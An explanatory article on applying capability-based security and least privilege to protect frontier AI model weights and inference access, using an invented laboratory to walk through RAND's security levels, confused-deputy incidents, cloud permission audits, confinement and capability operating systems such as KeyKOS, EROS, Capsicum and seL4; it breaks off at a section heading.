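# Capability-based security and least privilege for frontier AI model weights and inference access

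## What is protected, and what a capability is

Capability-based security controls access to computer systems through unforgeable tokens called capabilities. A person or program presents a capability to reach a resource, and the capability both names the resource and grants a stated use of it. A companion rule, least privilege, holds that each person or program should have only the access its current task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Both ideas date from the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s. They are now also used to protect frontier AI models, which match or exceed the most advanced models of their time.

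In writing on AI, "capability" usually means what a model can do. Here it has only its security sense, and "abilities" means what a model can do.

### Two ways to lose a model

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Most users have only inference access, which lets them send the model inputs and receive its outputs. Some developers also have a restricted model that only chosen people or organisations may query. A developer therefore faces two different risks, that someone copies the weights or that someone queries a model without permission.

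Once model weights are stolen, the developer cannot regain control of the copy. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for its study of weight theft. It said a thief would still need the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price $1,000 buys at least 200 million tokens, while training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief can run the copy without the developer's filters and monitoring, which are on the developer's machines, and can retrain it to weaken its refusals. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already "irreversibly leaked". The candidates are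 a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

Unauthorized queries do harm too, but the developer can cut them off. If a stranger steals a partner's access key, the model stays on the developer's machines, the filters still run, and a log can record what the stranger asks. Cancelling the key stops further queries, though the stranger keeps the answers already received. Those answers could be used to train another model. RAND includes this technique, called distillation, among the ways to steal a model, though most of its experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible such AI-specific attacks were. The stranger can collect more answers in six months than in an hour, so it matters how soon the developer notices the stolen key.

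The example throughout is an invented laboratory with 600 staff, 12 partner organisations and one restricted model, whose weight file is 1 terabyte. That size is realistic, since RAND put frontier models' weights in the terabytes. It also helps the defender, because a terabyte is hard to move unnoticed, whereas an engineer can memorise a model's architecture. Many of these people and partners need answers from the model, but very few need the file. RAND likewise observes that most uses of the weights at real developers do not require anyone to read them freely.

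### The access matrix

The usual way to write down who may do what comes from Lampson (1971), in *Protection*. It is a table, the access matrix, with a row for each party that can have access, a column for each thing that needs protection, and the permitted uses in the cells. Such a party is a principal, which may be a person, a program, a machine or an AI agent. Here are three of the laboratory's principals, set against the weight file and the query endpoint (the network address to which people send their inputs):

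| Principal | Weight file | Query endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Inference server, the program that runs the model | read | none |
| Researcher on the evaluation team | read | query |
| Partner organisation | none | query |

The first column is the weight file's access list, which allows the inference server and the researcher to read the file. A storage system that works this way keeps the list with the file and looks up the name of whoever tries to open it. The second row contains the researcher's capabilities, one for reading the weight file and one for querying the endpoint. A capability system gives her these as two tokens, and the storage system checks the token without needing to identify her.

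The full table would have 612 rows for staff and partners alone, plus more for servers, scripts and agents, and nearly every cell in the weight column should be empty. Lampson noted that such tables are sparse, which is why real systems store them by column or by row instead of as a whole grid.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that access lists and capabilities are not interchangeable, even though both can be read from the same cells, because the table is a snapshot and doesn't show how its cells change. In every access-list system they knew of, the power to change permissions goes with the resource, so whoever may edit the weight file's list may usually edit all of it. In a capability system, each holder manages its own tokens. Access lists also have to name their principals, which works well for a stable set such as 600 user accounts but badly for many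 programs that start and finish all day. Miller and colleagues concede that the matrix itself allows an access list of individual running programs, but they had never seen one.

They also point out that under an access list, a program refers to a file by the file's name but gets permission to use it through the program's own identity. A capability both refers to the file and grants permission to use it. The story of the billing file below shows why this difference matters.

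### Least privilege and ambient authority

Least privilege exists to remove entries like the researcher's "read" in the weight column. The classic statement of the rule, from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Suppose the researcher had to read the weights last spring to work on compressing the model. She now runs evaluations, which only require querying it, so the laboratory should remove the "read".

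Saltzer and Schroeder gave practical reasons for least privilege: it limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. If a copy of the weights turns up outside the laboratory and only three principals could read the file, investigators can start with those three. Because the unit of accountability is the principal rather than the human being, one person can have more than one. Saltzer and Schroeder suggested that people who need wide access only occasionally have two: an everyday principal without access to the valuable data, and a second one to use when they need that access.

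Programs are harder to restrict than people because, on an ordinary computer, every program the researcher starts runs with all of her access. If she can read the weight file, so can a plotting script she downloaded, although nobody decided that it should. This is ambient authority, which is access a program has merely by running under some identity, without naming the permission it is using. Removing her "read" permission also removes the script's, but the script can still query the model in her name.

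### What a capability is, and how it travels

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn set out the alternative at MIT in 1966, while working out how to let programs from many users safely share one machine. They gave each computation a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a stretch of memory, and specified whether the computation could read it, read and write it, or execute it as a program. A program referred to an object by its position in the list. If it referred to entry 4 and the list had no entry 4, or tried to write where the entry allowed only reading, the attempt failed. A program in such a system has no ambient authority over these objects, because it can reach only the ones on its list.

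Saltzer and Schroeder later defined a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" which proves that whoever presents it may use the object it names. They also sketched hardware that prevents forgery. Each word of memory has an extra bit that marks whether the word is a capability. Only special instructions can switch that bit on, and any ordinary write switches it off, so a program can't create a capability by writing the right digits. Machines on a network have no shared hardware to protect the bit, but cryptographic signatures can prevent forgery there.

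An unforgeable credential can still be stolen. Many of the keys and tokens in use today, including the partner's stolen key, are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them.

Three terms describe what can happen to a capability after someone issues it.

- Delegation is passing access on. A partner organisation lets its contractor's program query the model.
- Attenuation is making a weaker credential from a stronger one, with no way back. From its own allowance of 10,000 queries a day the partner makes a credential for 100 a day that expires on Friday, and gives the contractor that.
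- Revocation is ending access granted earlier. The partner dismisses the contractor on Wednesday and cancels the credential the same day.

Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 design had all three in some form. Levy's chapter *Early Capability Architectures* lists among its operations one that copied a capability to a subordinate computation with specified access rights and another that deleted the copy. A computation could pass on fewer rights than it had, but never more. Lampson added a flag to each entry in his matrix to control whether the holder could give the access to others. He pointed out that without this flag, a faulty subordinate program could give away access at will.

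Revocation is difficult in the simplest kind of capability system. As Saltzer and Schroeder observed, someone who has handed out a capability cannot disable the copy, and the recipient can make further copies without telling anyone. It is also hard to list everyone who can reach the object, because one would have to search every place where a capability might be. An access list provides this information directly, which is an advantage for anyone who has to audit the laboratory.

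The known remedy is an intermediary, which Miller and colleagues describe as a forwarder. The laboratory gives the partner a capability for a small program that passes queries to the model, and keeps the power to stop that program. Once the laboratory stops it, the partner's token and any copies of it no longer give access to the model. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) note in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* that if a networked service checks tokens entirely on its own, revoking one is extremely hard or even impossible, while asking a central service each time adds delay. They think the delay is usually worth it, which seems right for queries to a restricted model. For the weight file, withholding access in the first place matters much more than revocation, because cancelling a read permission doesn't affect copies already made.

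### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) describes how Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers, lost its billing records about eleven years earlier. He says he changed some inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to STAT, a file in SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare's engineers gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing file, BILL.

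A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and requested that it open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the licence for SYSX, and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing information.

It is hard to say what the programmers should have done. The compiler could have refused to write to any file in SYSX, but the programmers wrote the output code before SYSX existed, and a user with proper access to that directory might well want output there. It could have refused the name BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and every new one would require another change to the compiler. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence,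 and no way to specify which one applied to which file. This is why it is called a confused deputy, a program that someone induces to use its own permissions on behalf of a person who lacks them.

To repair its system, Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities. Some applications soon needed more than two, and programs also needed authority for things other than files. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

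With capabilities, the compiler starts with a capability to write to STAT but no permission for the directory. The user gives it a capability for the output file instead of just a name. To direct the output to BILL, the user would need a capability to write to BILL, which the user does not have. The compiler uses its own capability to write the statistics and the user's to write the debugging output. It does not have to inspect anything, and it cannot confuse the two, because neither file can be named without the permission that goes with it.

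The laboratory could lose its weights in the same way. Suppose a program that shrinks model files to run on cheaper hardware has permission to read the weight file. Its user enters the name of a file to convert and a folder for the result. Our researcher, who no longer has read access, enters the name of the weight file and her own folder, and a few hours later she has a working copy of the model. The access list on the weight file was correct throughout, since it included the converter and excluded her. If the converter had accepted only capabilities, she would have had to give it one for reading the weights, which she did not have.

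This only works if the converter loses its standing permission to read the weights. If it accepts capabilities but keeps that permission, it is as easy to misuse as before, and Hardy warns that systems which added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes suffered from the drawbacks of both. The design also doesn't stop a person who legitimately holds a read capability from abusing it. Hardy worked for Key Logic, the firm behind the capability-based operating system KeyKOS, so his remark that such systems were smaller than their rivals and performed excellently needs checking against other evidence.

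### Five levels of attacker

How much protection a laboratory needs depends on whom it expects to keep out. RAND proposed five security levels for weights, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker a system at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who put in moderate effort or have no particular target |
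| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist organisations and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they give top priority |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers its level is meant for, or most of them. For SL5, it says only that someone could plausibly claim this, and in 2024 it judged SL5 "currently not possible". Its experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. A few thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

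RAND lists least privilege from SL1 onwards. Protection against insiders begins only at SL3, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. A laboratory that meets SL2 therefore has no assurance against any of its own 600 staff, or against an outsider who has taken over an employee's account. SL3 requires fewer people to have access to the weights, and software that lets those people work with the weights but makes copying them difficult. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, which for this laboratory might mean 20 or 30. Others thought so deep a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Before choosing between these views, the laboratory has to find out how many of the 600 can read the weights file today.

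## Finding out who can already reach the weights

To count who can already reach the weights, the laboratory has to list every copy of them and every principal that can get to one. It can start with the access list on the main weight file, but that list doesn't cover copies stored elsewhere or people who can get a listed program to fetch the file for them.

### Finding the copies

Ordinary work produces extra copies of the weights. Training runs save intermediate snapshots called checkpoints, backup systems duplicate files every night, and researchers make temporary copies and forget to delete them. RAND lists taking such copies among the ways to steal a model, because the security team may not know about them or may protect them less well than the main file. Other organisations have lost data this way. Attackers got Uber's user data from backups outside its main systems, and a thief took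 a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel.

AI companies have had the same habit. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware, including laptops. Thiergart, who co-leads a group of about 40 people working towards SL5, expected the practice to decline but gave no figures.

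For SL2, RAND calls for storing weights only on servers, and for the developer to either block copies that break the rules or regularly search its network for them. At SL3, the weights are stored in a few centrally managed places, and employees can't simply make another copy. RAND calls centralization a prerequisite for many other controls, which makes sense because a strict access list on one file doesn't protect a duplicate on another server.

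Searching for 1-terabyte files will easily find full-size copies, but it will miss copies that have been compressed or split. RAND notes that models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight. If our laboratory's file uses 16 bits per weight, someone could have a 4-bit version of about 250 gigabytes, or the whole file split into hundreds of pieces. Logs of large reads from the main file help find these copies, because most of them began with such a read.

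Suppose the search finds the main file, a backup and two checkpoints left over from training. Nobody needs the checkpoints, so the laboratory deletes them, which is probably the easiest improvement it can make.

### A checklist of ways in

RAND's catalogue of 38 attack vectors, or methods that could help an attacker steal weights, is a good checklist for the list of principals. RAND included a method if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The right-hand column below lists suggestions for what the laboratory could record under each of the catalogue's nine categories.

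| Category | Methods | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Machines that can read the weights, and how fast they get security updates |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Passwords, keys and tokens that open the weights, and where they are |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Who runs the sign-in system and the store of encryption keys |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Spare copies, faulty settings, emergency ways in |
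| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Machine-learning software on those machines, and who can query the model |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Network links and removable drives, even for "isolated" machines |
| Physical access | 7 | Rooms and racks with a copy, and who can enter |
| Supply chain | 3 | Outside software, equipment and vendors |
| Human intelligence, such as bribes and extortion | 5 | Everyone who turns up in the other rows |

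A permissions review mainly covers credentials, the access control system and ways to bypass it, which account for only 11 of the 38 attack methods. RAND warns that investing against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. For example, someone could still steal a disk containing the weights from a laboratory with perfect cloud permissions.

The list should also include people with emergency access. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers of defence, a few people, perhaps in operations or the legal department, may have "break glass" access, for example to all the encryption keys. RAND is particularly concerned about this route because it avoids so many defences and some of these departments are not very technical. If the laboratory encrypts its weights, anyone who can get both the file and the key can reach them.

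### Permission and authority

Researchers who work on capability systems distinguish permission from authority. A principal's permissions are what the policy directly allows it to do, while its authority is everything it can bring about, directly or indirectly, such as through roles it can take on and programs that act on its requests. The user who overwrote Tymshare's billing file had no permission to write to it but had the authority to do so, because the compiler would write there on request.

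Suppose the access list on the laboratory's weight file includes 10 people, plus three non-human principals that each have a good reason to be there.

- A maintenance role. In cloud systems, a role is a set of permissions that people or programs can take on temporarily. This one is for looking after the inference server, and 18 engineers may assume it.
- The build system, which assembles and tests new versions of the inference software. It reads the weights to check that each version works. It runs whatever test scripts it finds, and 25 people can edit those scripts.
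- A backup account, which copies the file to separate storage every night. Nine IT administrators can restore anything from that storage.

Some of these people are also among the original 10, but otherwise the groups don't overlap.

| Route to the weights | People who can use it | Not already among the 10 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named on the access list | 10 | – | 10 |
| Maintenance role | 18 | 12 | 22 |
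| Build system | 25 | 21 | 43 |
| Backup account | 9 | 7 | 50 |

Our researcher is one of the 21. The laboratory took away her permission to read the weights, but she can still copy them to her own folder by adding a line to a test script. A colleague might notice the line, but no access rule stops her. An outsider who takes over her account can do the same.

RAND's benchmark for SL3 allows no more than 20 people the ability to copy the weights. The laboratory has 10 people on its access list, but 50 can actually copy the weights, so it cannot claim to meet this limit.

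Authority also depends on how programs behave. If the build system ran only scripts that the 10 had approved, the other 21 could no longer use it to reach the weights, even though the access list would not have changed. So reading the policy isn't enough to determine who can reach the file.

### Searching for paths by machine

A person can trace three routes by hand, but not the thousands of rules in a large company's cloud. Amazon's tool Zelkova analyses IAM policies automatically. It translates a policy into a logical formula and gives it to an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any combination of values can make the formula true. For the laboratory, the formula could be that a request to read the weight file comes from someone other than the 10 and the policy allows it. If such a request exists, the solver can return it as an example. If the solver finds that none exists, it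 has proved this for every possible request, which trial and error cannot do. One use of Zelkova is to check whether a storage bucket, the cloud's equivalent of a folder, is open to the public.

Such a check of the laboratory's access list would find the maintenance role, the build system or the backup account. But it covers only the current policies. Suppose a helpdesk employee, who is not among the 50, is allowed to edit the list of people who can assume the maintenance role. He can't read the weights now, but he can add himself to the list, assume the role and then read them. A check of his current access would find nothing wrong.

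*Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) applies model checking to attacks of this kind in AWS, Amazon's cloud. In model checking, a system is described as a set of yes-or-no facts, with rules for how each action changes them. A program then searches for a sequence of actions that ends in a forbidden state. In the helpdesk case, the facts would be whether the employee is on the role's list, has assumed the role and has read the weights. All three are false at the start. Editing the list allows him to assume the role, which allows him to read the weights. The program reports that sequence, so the laboratory knows which step to block.

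Shevrin and Margalit found existing misconfigurations in real AWS environments. Their method detected multi-step attacks in under a minute in setups with tens of accounts and hundreds of resources. The work was peer-reviewed and appeared at USENIX Security, whereas most published numbers in this field come from vendors.

Neither approach finds all 50 from policies alone. The policies show that the build system may read the weights, but whether it will run any script an engineer writes depends on its own code. Someone has to add that fact to the description, or the result will omit the 21 script editors. Cloud policies also don't show whether somebody has a copy on a laptop.

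### A confused deputy at Capital One

In 2019 an intruder used one of Capital One's own servers as a confused deputy. The bank stored customer data in Amazon's cloud, where a firewall was misconfigured. The firewall forwarded the intruder's outside request to an internal address where cloud machines collect temporary credentials for their own roles. The service at that address was reachable only from inside and did not check on whose behalf a machine made a request, so it issued the firewall's credentials. The firewall returned them to the intruder, who used them to list and copy files from the bank's storage. According to RAND, the fault gave access to the bank account information of 80,000 customers.

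This went further than the Tymshare case, in which the compiler only misused its authority. The firewall disclosed its credentials, so the intruder could then use them directly, without a deputy.

Least privilege would have limited the damage, since a firewall rarely needs to read customer files. Broad storage access for machines was still common four years later. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) found that more than 70% of AWS accounts had at least one virtual machine with access to every storage bucket.

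A data perimeter could also have helped. This is a rule that makes the cloud refuse even a valid credential unless the request comes from a trusted account or network. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 55% of AWS customers used some form of data perimeter, up from 40% in 2025. Most applied it to individual buckets, and only 2.3% used the more common of two mechanisms that cover a whole organisation. A laboratory mainly worried about a single file could reasonably start with a rule on that file's bucket. Datadog also describes how AI agents now combine exposed credential services of this kind with overly broad permissions in intrusions lasting several days.

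### How much access goes unused

Nearly all the figures on excess cloud permissions come from vendors that sell products for reducing those permissions. The vendors mostly sample their own customers, who may not represent companies in general, let alone AI laboratories.

Three Microsoft reports found that cloud "identities", the industry's word for principals, use few of their permissions. The *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) used risk assessments at more than 150 organisations and found that over 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. The 2023 edition, based on over 500 assessments, found that 1% of permissions were in use and that more than 60% of identities had used none of theirs for 90 days. The *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* covered 209 million identities in Microsoft customers' clouds during 2023 and found that 2% of permissions were in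 use. It classed over half of the identities as "super identities", with access to all permissions and all resources.

These percentages sound worse than they are. In 2023, Microsoft counted 51,000 permissions, apparently the number of distinct permissions across the cloud platforms. An administrator who has them all and uses 500 would be using about 1%, though 500 different operations is a lot of work. The 2024 report also mistakenly gives a ratio of ten software identities to each human one, while its own totals of 174.3 million and 34.5 million make it about five.

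Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 680,000 identities in 18,000 cloud accounts at 200 organisations for its report *IAM Your Defense Against Cloud Threats*. It found that 99% had excessive permissions, meaning permissions unused for 60 days or more. A single unused permission seems to be enough to qualify, which would make a result close to 100% unsurprising. The report's figures on ready-made policies are more helpful. Amazon's policies grant 2,320 permissions on average, compared with 491 for policies that customers manage themselves, so a laboratory can avoid much of the excess by writing its own.

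Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) repeats the 99% figure without dating it. The figure is almost certainly the count that the company first published in *Unit 42 Cloud Threat Report, Volume 6* (2022), since both cover 680,000 identities.

Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use* reports that another vendor, Permiso, found in 2022 that users and roles used 5.3% of their permissions. Products that monitor cloud security used 11% of theirs. The percentage varies with the vendor and its counting method, but every vendor found that most permissions go unused, and there is no obvious reason why an AI laboratory would be different.

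None of these counts measures how often attackers exploit unused permissions. Incident data from Palo Alto Networks comes closer. The company responded to more than 750 major incidents in 2025 and says that identity weaknesses played a material part in almost 90% of its investigations. But that category includes stolen passwords and hijacked sessions as well as excess permissions, and the sample includes only organisations that sought help with a serious incident.

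In one of those cases, attackers used access tokens from a sales tool to get into a company's customer database. When the company reviewed the incident, it found nearly 100 other outside services connected to the same database, many of which were dormant, unmonitored or in the name of former employees.

Datadog's study, from November 2026, is the newest. It covers thousands of organisations and doesn't count unused permissions, but it does examine routes like those in the laboratory's table. It found that the automated pipelines which build and deploy software usually have broad permissions, and that 14% of organisations run virtual machines in the AWS account from which they manage all their others, up from 9% a year earlier. An attacker who takes over one such machine may be able to compromise the whole organisation. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) describes another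 route, finding that Amazon's AI services could assume a role with seriously excessive permissions at 18% of organisations.

These routes matter more now because attackers have more ways to take over a program. Datadog found that the median cloud service had 4 serious known vulnerabilities in February 2026 and 16 in November. An attacker who controls the build system, for example, can read whatever that system can.

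### Trimming from usage logs

Microsoft recommends limiting people and programs to the permissions they have used in the past. The laboratory could take the last 90 days of logs, list the permissions each person or program used, and switch off the rest. If this blocks a legitimate request, the laboratory would switch the required permission back on.

Suppose 4 of the 10 people on the access list have not read the weights in that time. The laboratory removes their names, but all 4 can also assume the maintenance role, so 50 people can still reach the file.

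The build system is a harder case because it reads the weights every day. 21 people could misuse its permission, but the logs record the reads only under the build system's name. Judging by the logs alone, this permission is one of the most used in the laboratory and the last that anyone should cut. Here the laboratory has to change how the work is done. If the build system tests new software on a small dummy model, it no longer needs the real weights, and the total falls to 29. If the laboratory encrypts the backup with a key that the IT administrators don't have, the total falls to 22.

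Logs are more useful for the maintenance role, since they record who assumes it. Suppose 9 of the 18 engineers have not assumed the role in 90 days, including the 4 the laboratory has just removed from the access list. Removing all 9 from the role reduces the total to 13.

One of those 9 may be the engineer who moves the model to new machines once a year. A 90-day log has only about a one in four chance of including that move, and a log covering the 60 days that Unit 42 used has a one in six chance, so either would probably make her permission look unnecessary. A 13-month log would include the move, but it would also make permissions look necessary when people stopped needing them long ago, such as our researcher's access for last spring's compression work.

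Logs can also make a permission look more necessary than it is. If an intruder has been reading the weights through someone's account, that account's permission will look well used.

The laboratory may discover its mistake in an emergency, such as an outage in which nobody can restore the model. Under that pressure, an administrator is likely to grant more access than the repair requires. RAND describes how attackers might exploit this by disrupting an important service on purpose, expecting staff to bypass defences in the rush to fix it.

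It helps to ask each team about its rare tasks before removing permissions, and to rehearse a restore afterwards with the permissions that remain. Microsoft advises granting high-risk permissions only on demand, for a limited time and with approval. The engineer would then have no access to the weights for most of the year, and would request it on the day of the move.

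## Choosing between access lists and capabilities: evidence from operating systems

Trimming the access list cut the number of people who could reach the laboratory's weights from 50 to 13. But an access list doesn't control what a permitted program does with the file after opening it. Suppose the laboratory licenses a compression program from a vendor, and one of the 13 runs it on the weights. On an ordinary operating system, the program gets all of that employee's access. It can read the weight file, as intended, but it can also open a network connection and send the file to the vendor.

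Capabilities are supposed to prevent this. Operating systems researchers have spent fifty years testing whether they do and what drawbacks they have, mostly by building and measuring systems.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except its caller. He listed ways a rented program could leak its customer's data to its owner. It could keep the data until the owner next runs the program, write the data to a file the owner can read, or send the owner a message. If the owner charges by the amount of work done, the program could also encode the data in the amounts billed.

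The hardest leaks to stop use covert channels, which are system features not intended to carry information. A program can lock and unlock a file in a pattern, or alternate between heavy and light processor use, while an accomplice on the same machine records the pattern as ones and zeros. Lampson thought a system had a large but finite number of these channels, and doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to list them all. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close the ordinary channels with little overhead, but closing the covert ones seemed to carry a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty", according to lecture slides from Purdue University.

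How much a covert channel matters depends on the size of the secret. The laboratory's weight file is 8 trillion bits. A channel that carries 1,000 bits a second would need about 250 years to leak it, and a channel that carries a million would need about three months. The faster channel would leak the 4-bit version of the model in 23 days. But if the laboratory encrypts the weights with a 256-bit key, even the slower channel can leak the key in about a quarter of a second. A cap on outbound data therefore does a lot to protect the weights but very little to protect the key.

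### KeyKOS and EROS

Tymshare, the company that lost its billing file, began developing a capability-based operating system in 1975, partly to serve customers who didn't trust one another. The system, KeyKOS, went into commercial use in January 1983. Its programs can't access anything except through capabilities, known in KeyKOS as keys.

*Security in KeyKOS*, by Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, describes how the system keeps keys apart from data. It stores data in pages of 4,096 bytes and keys in separate nodes, which hold 16 keys each. A program refers to a key by its slot number and never handles the key itself, so it can't forge a key or hide one in a data file.

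This separation makes confinement possible. Rajunas and colleagues consider almost exactly the laboratory's case, in which one party has an algorithm that others may use but not copy, and another has data that the algorithm may process but not keep. The vendor puts its compression program into a factory, a system component that produces running copies of a program without revealing how the program works. Before running the program, the laboratory has KeyKOS check which keys each new copy would start with. Read-only keys are acceptable if everything reachable through them is also read-only. If the vendor included a key to its own storage, the check finds it and the laboratory can refuse to run the program. If the program passes, the laboratory creates a copy in its own storage and gives that copy the weights.

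KeyKOS does not examine the vendor's code during this check. Even malicious code cannot send the file anywhere without a suitable key. This check is much easier than scanning programs for malicious behaviour.

EROS was a successor to KeyKOS for ordinary PC processors. *Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism* (Shapiro and Weber, 2000) gives a formal proof that this kind of check works. In a mailing-list discussion, Shapiro (2005) said that the proof covers the algorithm and that his group had also done "a fairly serious model checking effort" on the real code, though he accepted that bugs might remain. One check covers a program and everything it starts, so the command shell runs the check routinely and few other programs need to.

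Shapiro also conceded that covert channels make it impossible to confine data absolutely, although a system can confine authority. An outsider can't receive a capability through a covert channel. He can at most signal to the confined program to use its capability for him, and only until the laboratory stops the program. Brunswick (2005), who was questioning Shapiro, liked this point but was less sure of his claim that covert channels let a program disclose information but don't let outsiders steal it. Brunswick thought bugs might make disclosure too easy to provoke. Shapiro's concession matters to the laboratory because weights are data. EROS could guarantee that the compression program has no ordinary route to the vendor, but it couldn't guarantee that no information gets out.

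Some evidence supports Hardy's remark that capability systems performed excellently, though part of it comes from his own firm. In *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues built a version of UNIX on KeyKOS and compared it with a UNIX based on Mach 2.5, another operating system kernel (the core that controls the hardware and all other programs).

| Test | UNIX on KeyKOS | UNIX on Mach 2.5 |
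|---|---|---|
| Simplest request to the system | 12,000 per second | 30,000 per second |
| Open and close a file | 714 per second | 2,777 per second |
| Duplicate a process and end it | 64 per second | 10 per second |
| Pass data between programs and back | 0.59 MB per second | 1.05 MB per second |
| Disk access program | 4 seconds | 26 seconds |

Bomberger and colleagues called these results mixed and the comparison limited. They blamed the slow opening of files on their decision to make the record for each file a separate protected program, which they had done to see how far they could take the idea. So dividing a system into small pieces with little privilege slows particular operations, and designers can choose which ones.

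Shapiro, Smith and Farber (1999) compared EROS, a capability-based operating system, with Linux on seven basic operations. EROS was faster on six. For example, creating a process took 0.66 milliseconds on EROS and 1.92 on Linux. EROS was slower on the simplest system request, which took 1.6 microseconds compared with 0.7 on Linux. Shapiro and colleagues also reported that a message between two programs took 640 processor cycles on EROS and 454 on L4, a kernel known for its speed that didn't then identify programs by capability. Although these tests timed single operations rather than whole workloads, they are good evidence against the belief, common at the time, that capability systems had to be slow.

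Neither system displaced the mainstream ones. Most existing software is written to open files by name, and I/O speeds and proofs don't matter much to someone whose existing software won't run.

### Adding capabilities to ordinary systems

Ordinary systems already contain something close to capabilities. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* illustrates this with two UNIX commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user gives the program two names. The program must open the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files first and passes the program two file descriptors, which are references to files that are already open. The program needs no other access to copy the file, but UNIX still gives it all of the user's access.

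Capsicum removes that extra access. Researchers at Cambridge and Google published it in 2010 as an addition to FreeBSD, a UNIX-like system that later adopted it. A program first opens what it needs and then switches into "capability mode". From then on it can't open files or network connections by name. It can use only the descriptors it has, and each of these can be restricted, for example to reading.

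Some programs were much harder to convert than others. The first conversion of tcpdump, a tool that analyses network traffic, added only two lines. But the tool could then no longer look up machine names, because the sandbox blocked the files and connections that the standard library tried to open in the background. The compression tool gzip needed about 400 lines, because the conversion had to separate its main program from the part that handles untrusted data. Google's Chromium browser needed about 100 lines, because its developers had already divided it into separate processes. The sandbox added a little over 2 milliseconds per file in gzip, which is noticeable for very small files but irrelevant for a 1-terabyte one.

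The laboratory could write a short launcher that opens the weight file for reading and an output file for writing, gives up all other access, and only then starts the vendor's code. The code could not name a network address. This protection depends on the FreeBSD kernel, so anyone who can exploit a flaw in that kernel can get around it.

### A kernel with a proof

seL4 addresses the kernel itself. It is a microkernel, which means that it contains only the most basic functions and leaves the rest, such as file systems and device drivers, to separate programs outside it. It has about 9,000 lines of C code and controls access with capabilities. A team in Sydney proved in 2009 that the code does what its specification requires. The work, including the tools for it, took roughly 20 person-years.

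*seL4 Enforces Integrity*, by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, then proved upper bounds on what each component can write to and on how access rights can change. Both proofs are machine-checked and apply to the C code. This is stronger evidence than EROS has, where the proof concerned an algorithm and the connection to the code relied on model checking.

A limit on writing doesn't directly stop anyone from reading the weights. A later proof, from 2013, covers the flow of information between components but leaves out timing channels. All these results assume that the hardware works correctly, that the start-up code and a small amount of assembly code are right, and that devices with direct access to memory can't bypass the kernel. They also depend on the configuration. If the laboratory gives the compression program a capability for the network, even a correct kernel will let the program use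 it.

The American defence research agency DARPA tested seL4 in its HACMS programme (2012–2017). Engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. In one trial, professional attackers started with control of a part of the helicopter's computer that wasn't essential for flight. They had six weeks to reach the flight systems from there and failed. The trial was a demanding test of separation inside a machine, but the helicopter had a fixed set of tasks that the engineers could describe completely in advance. That is much harder to do for a research cluster on which 600 people try new things every day.

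seL4 is also in commercial use. The Chinese carmaker NIO, for instance, has built it into the operating system for its electric cars. This is still a long way from running an AI laboratory's servers, which need drivers for accelerators (the chips that run models) and a large amount of software written for Linux.

### Capabilities in the processor

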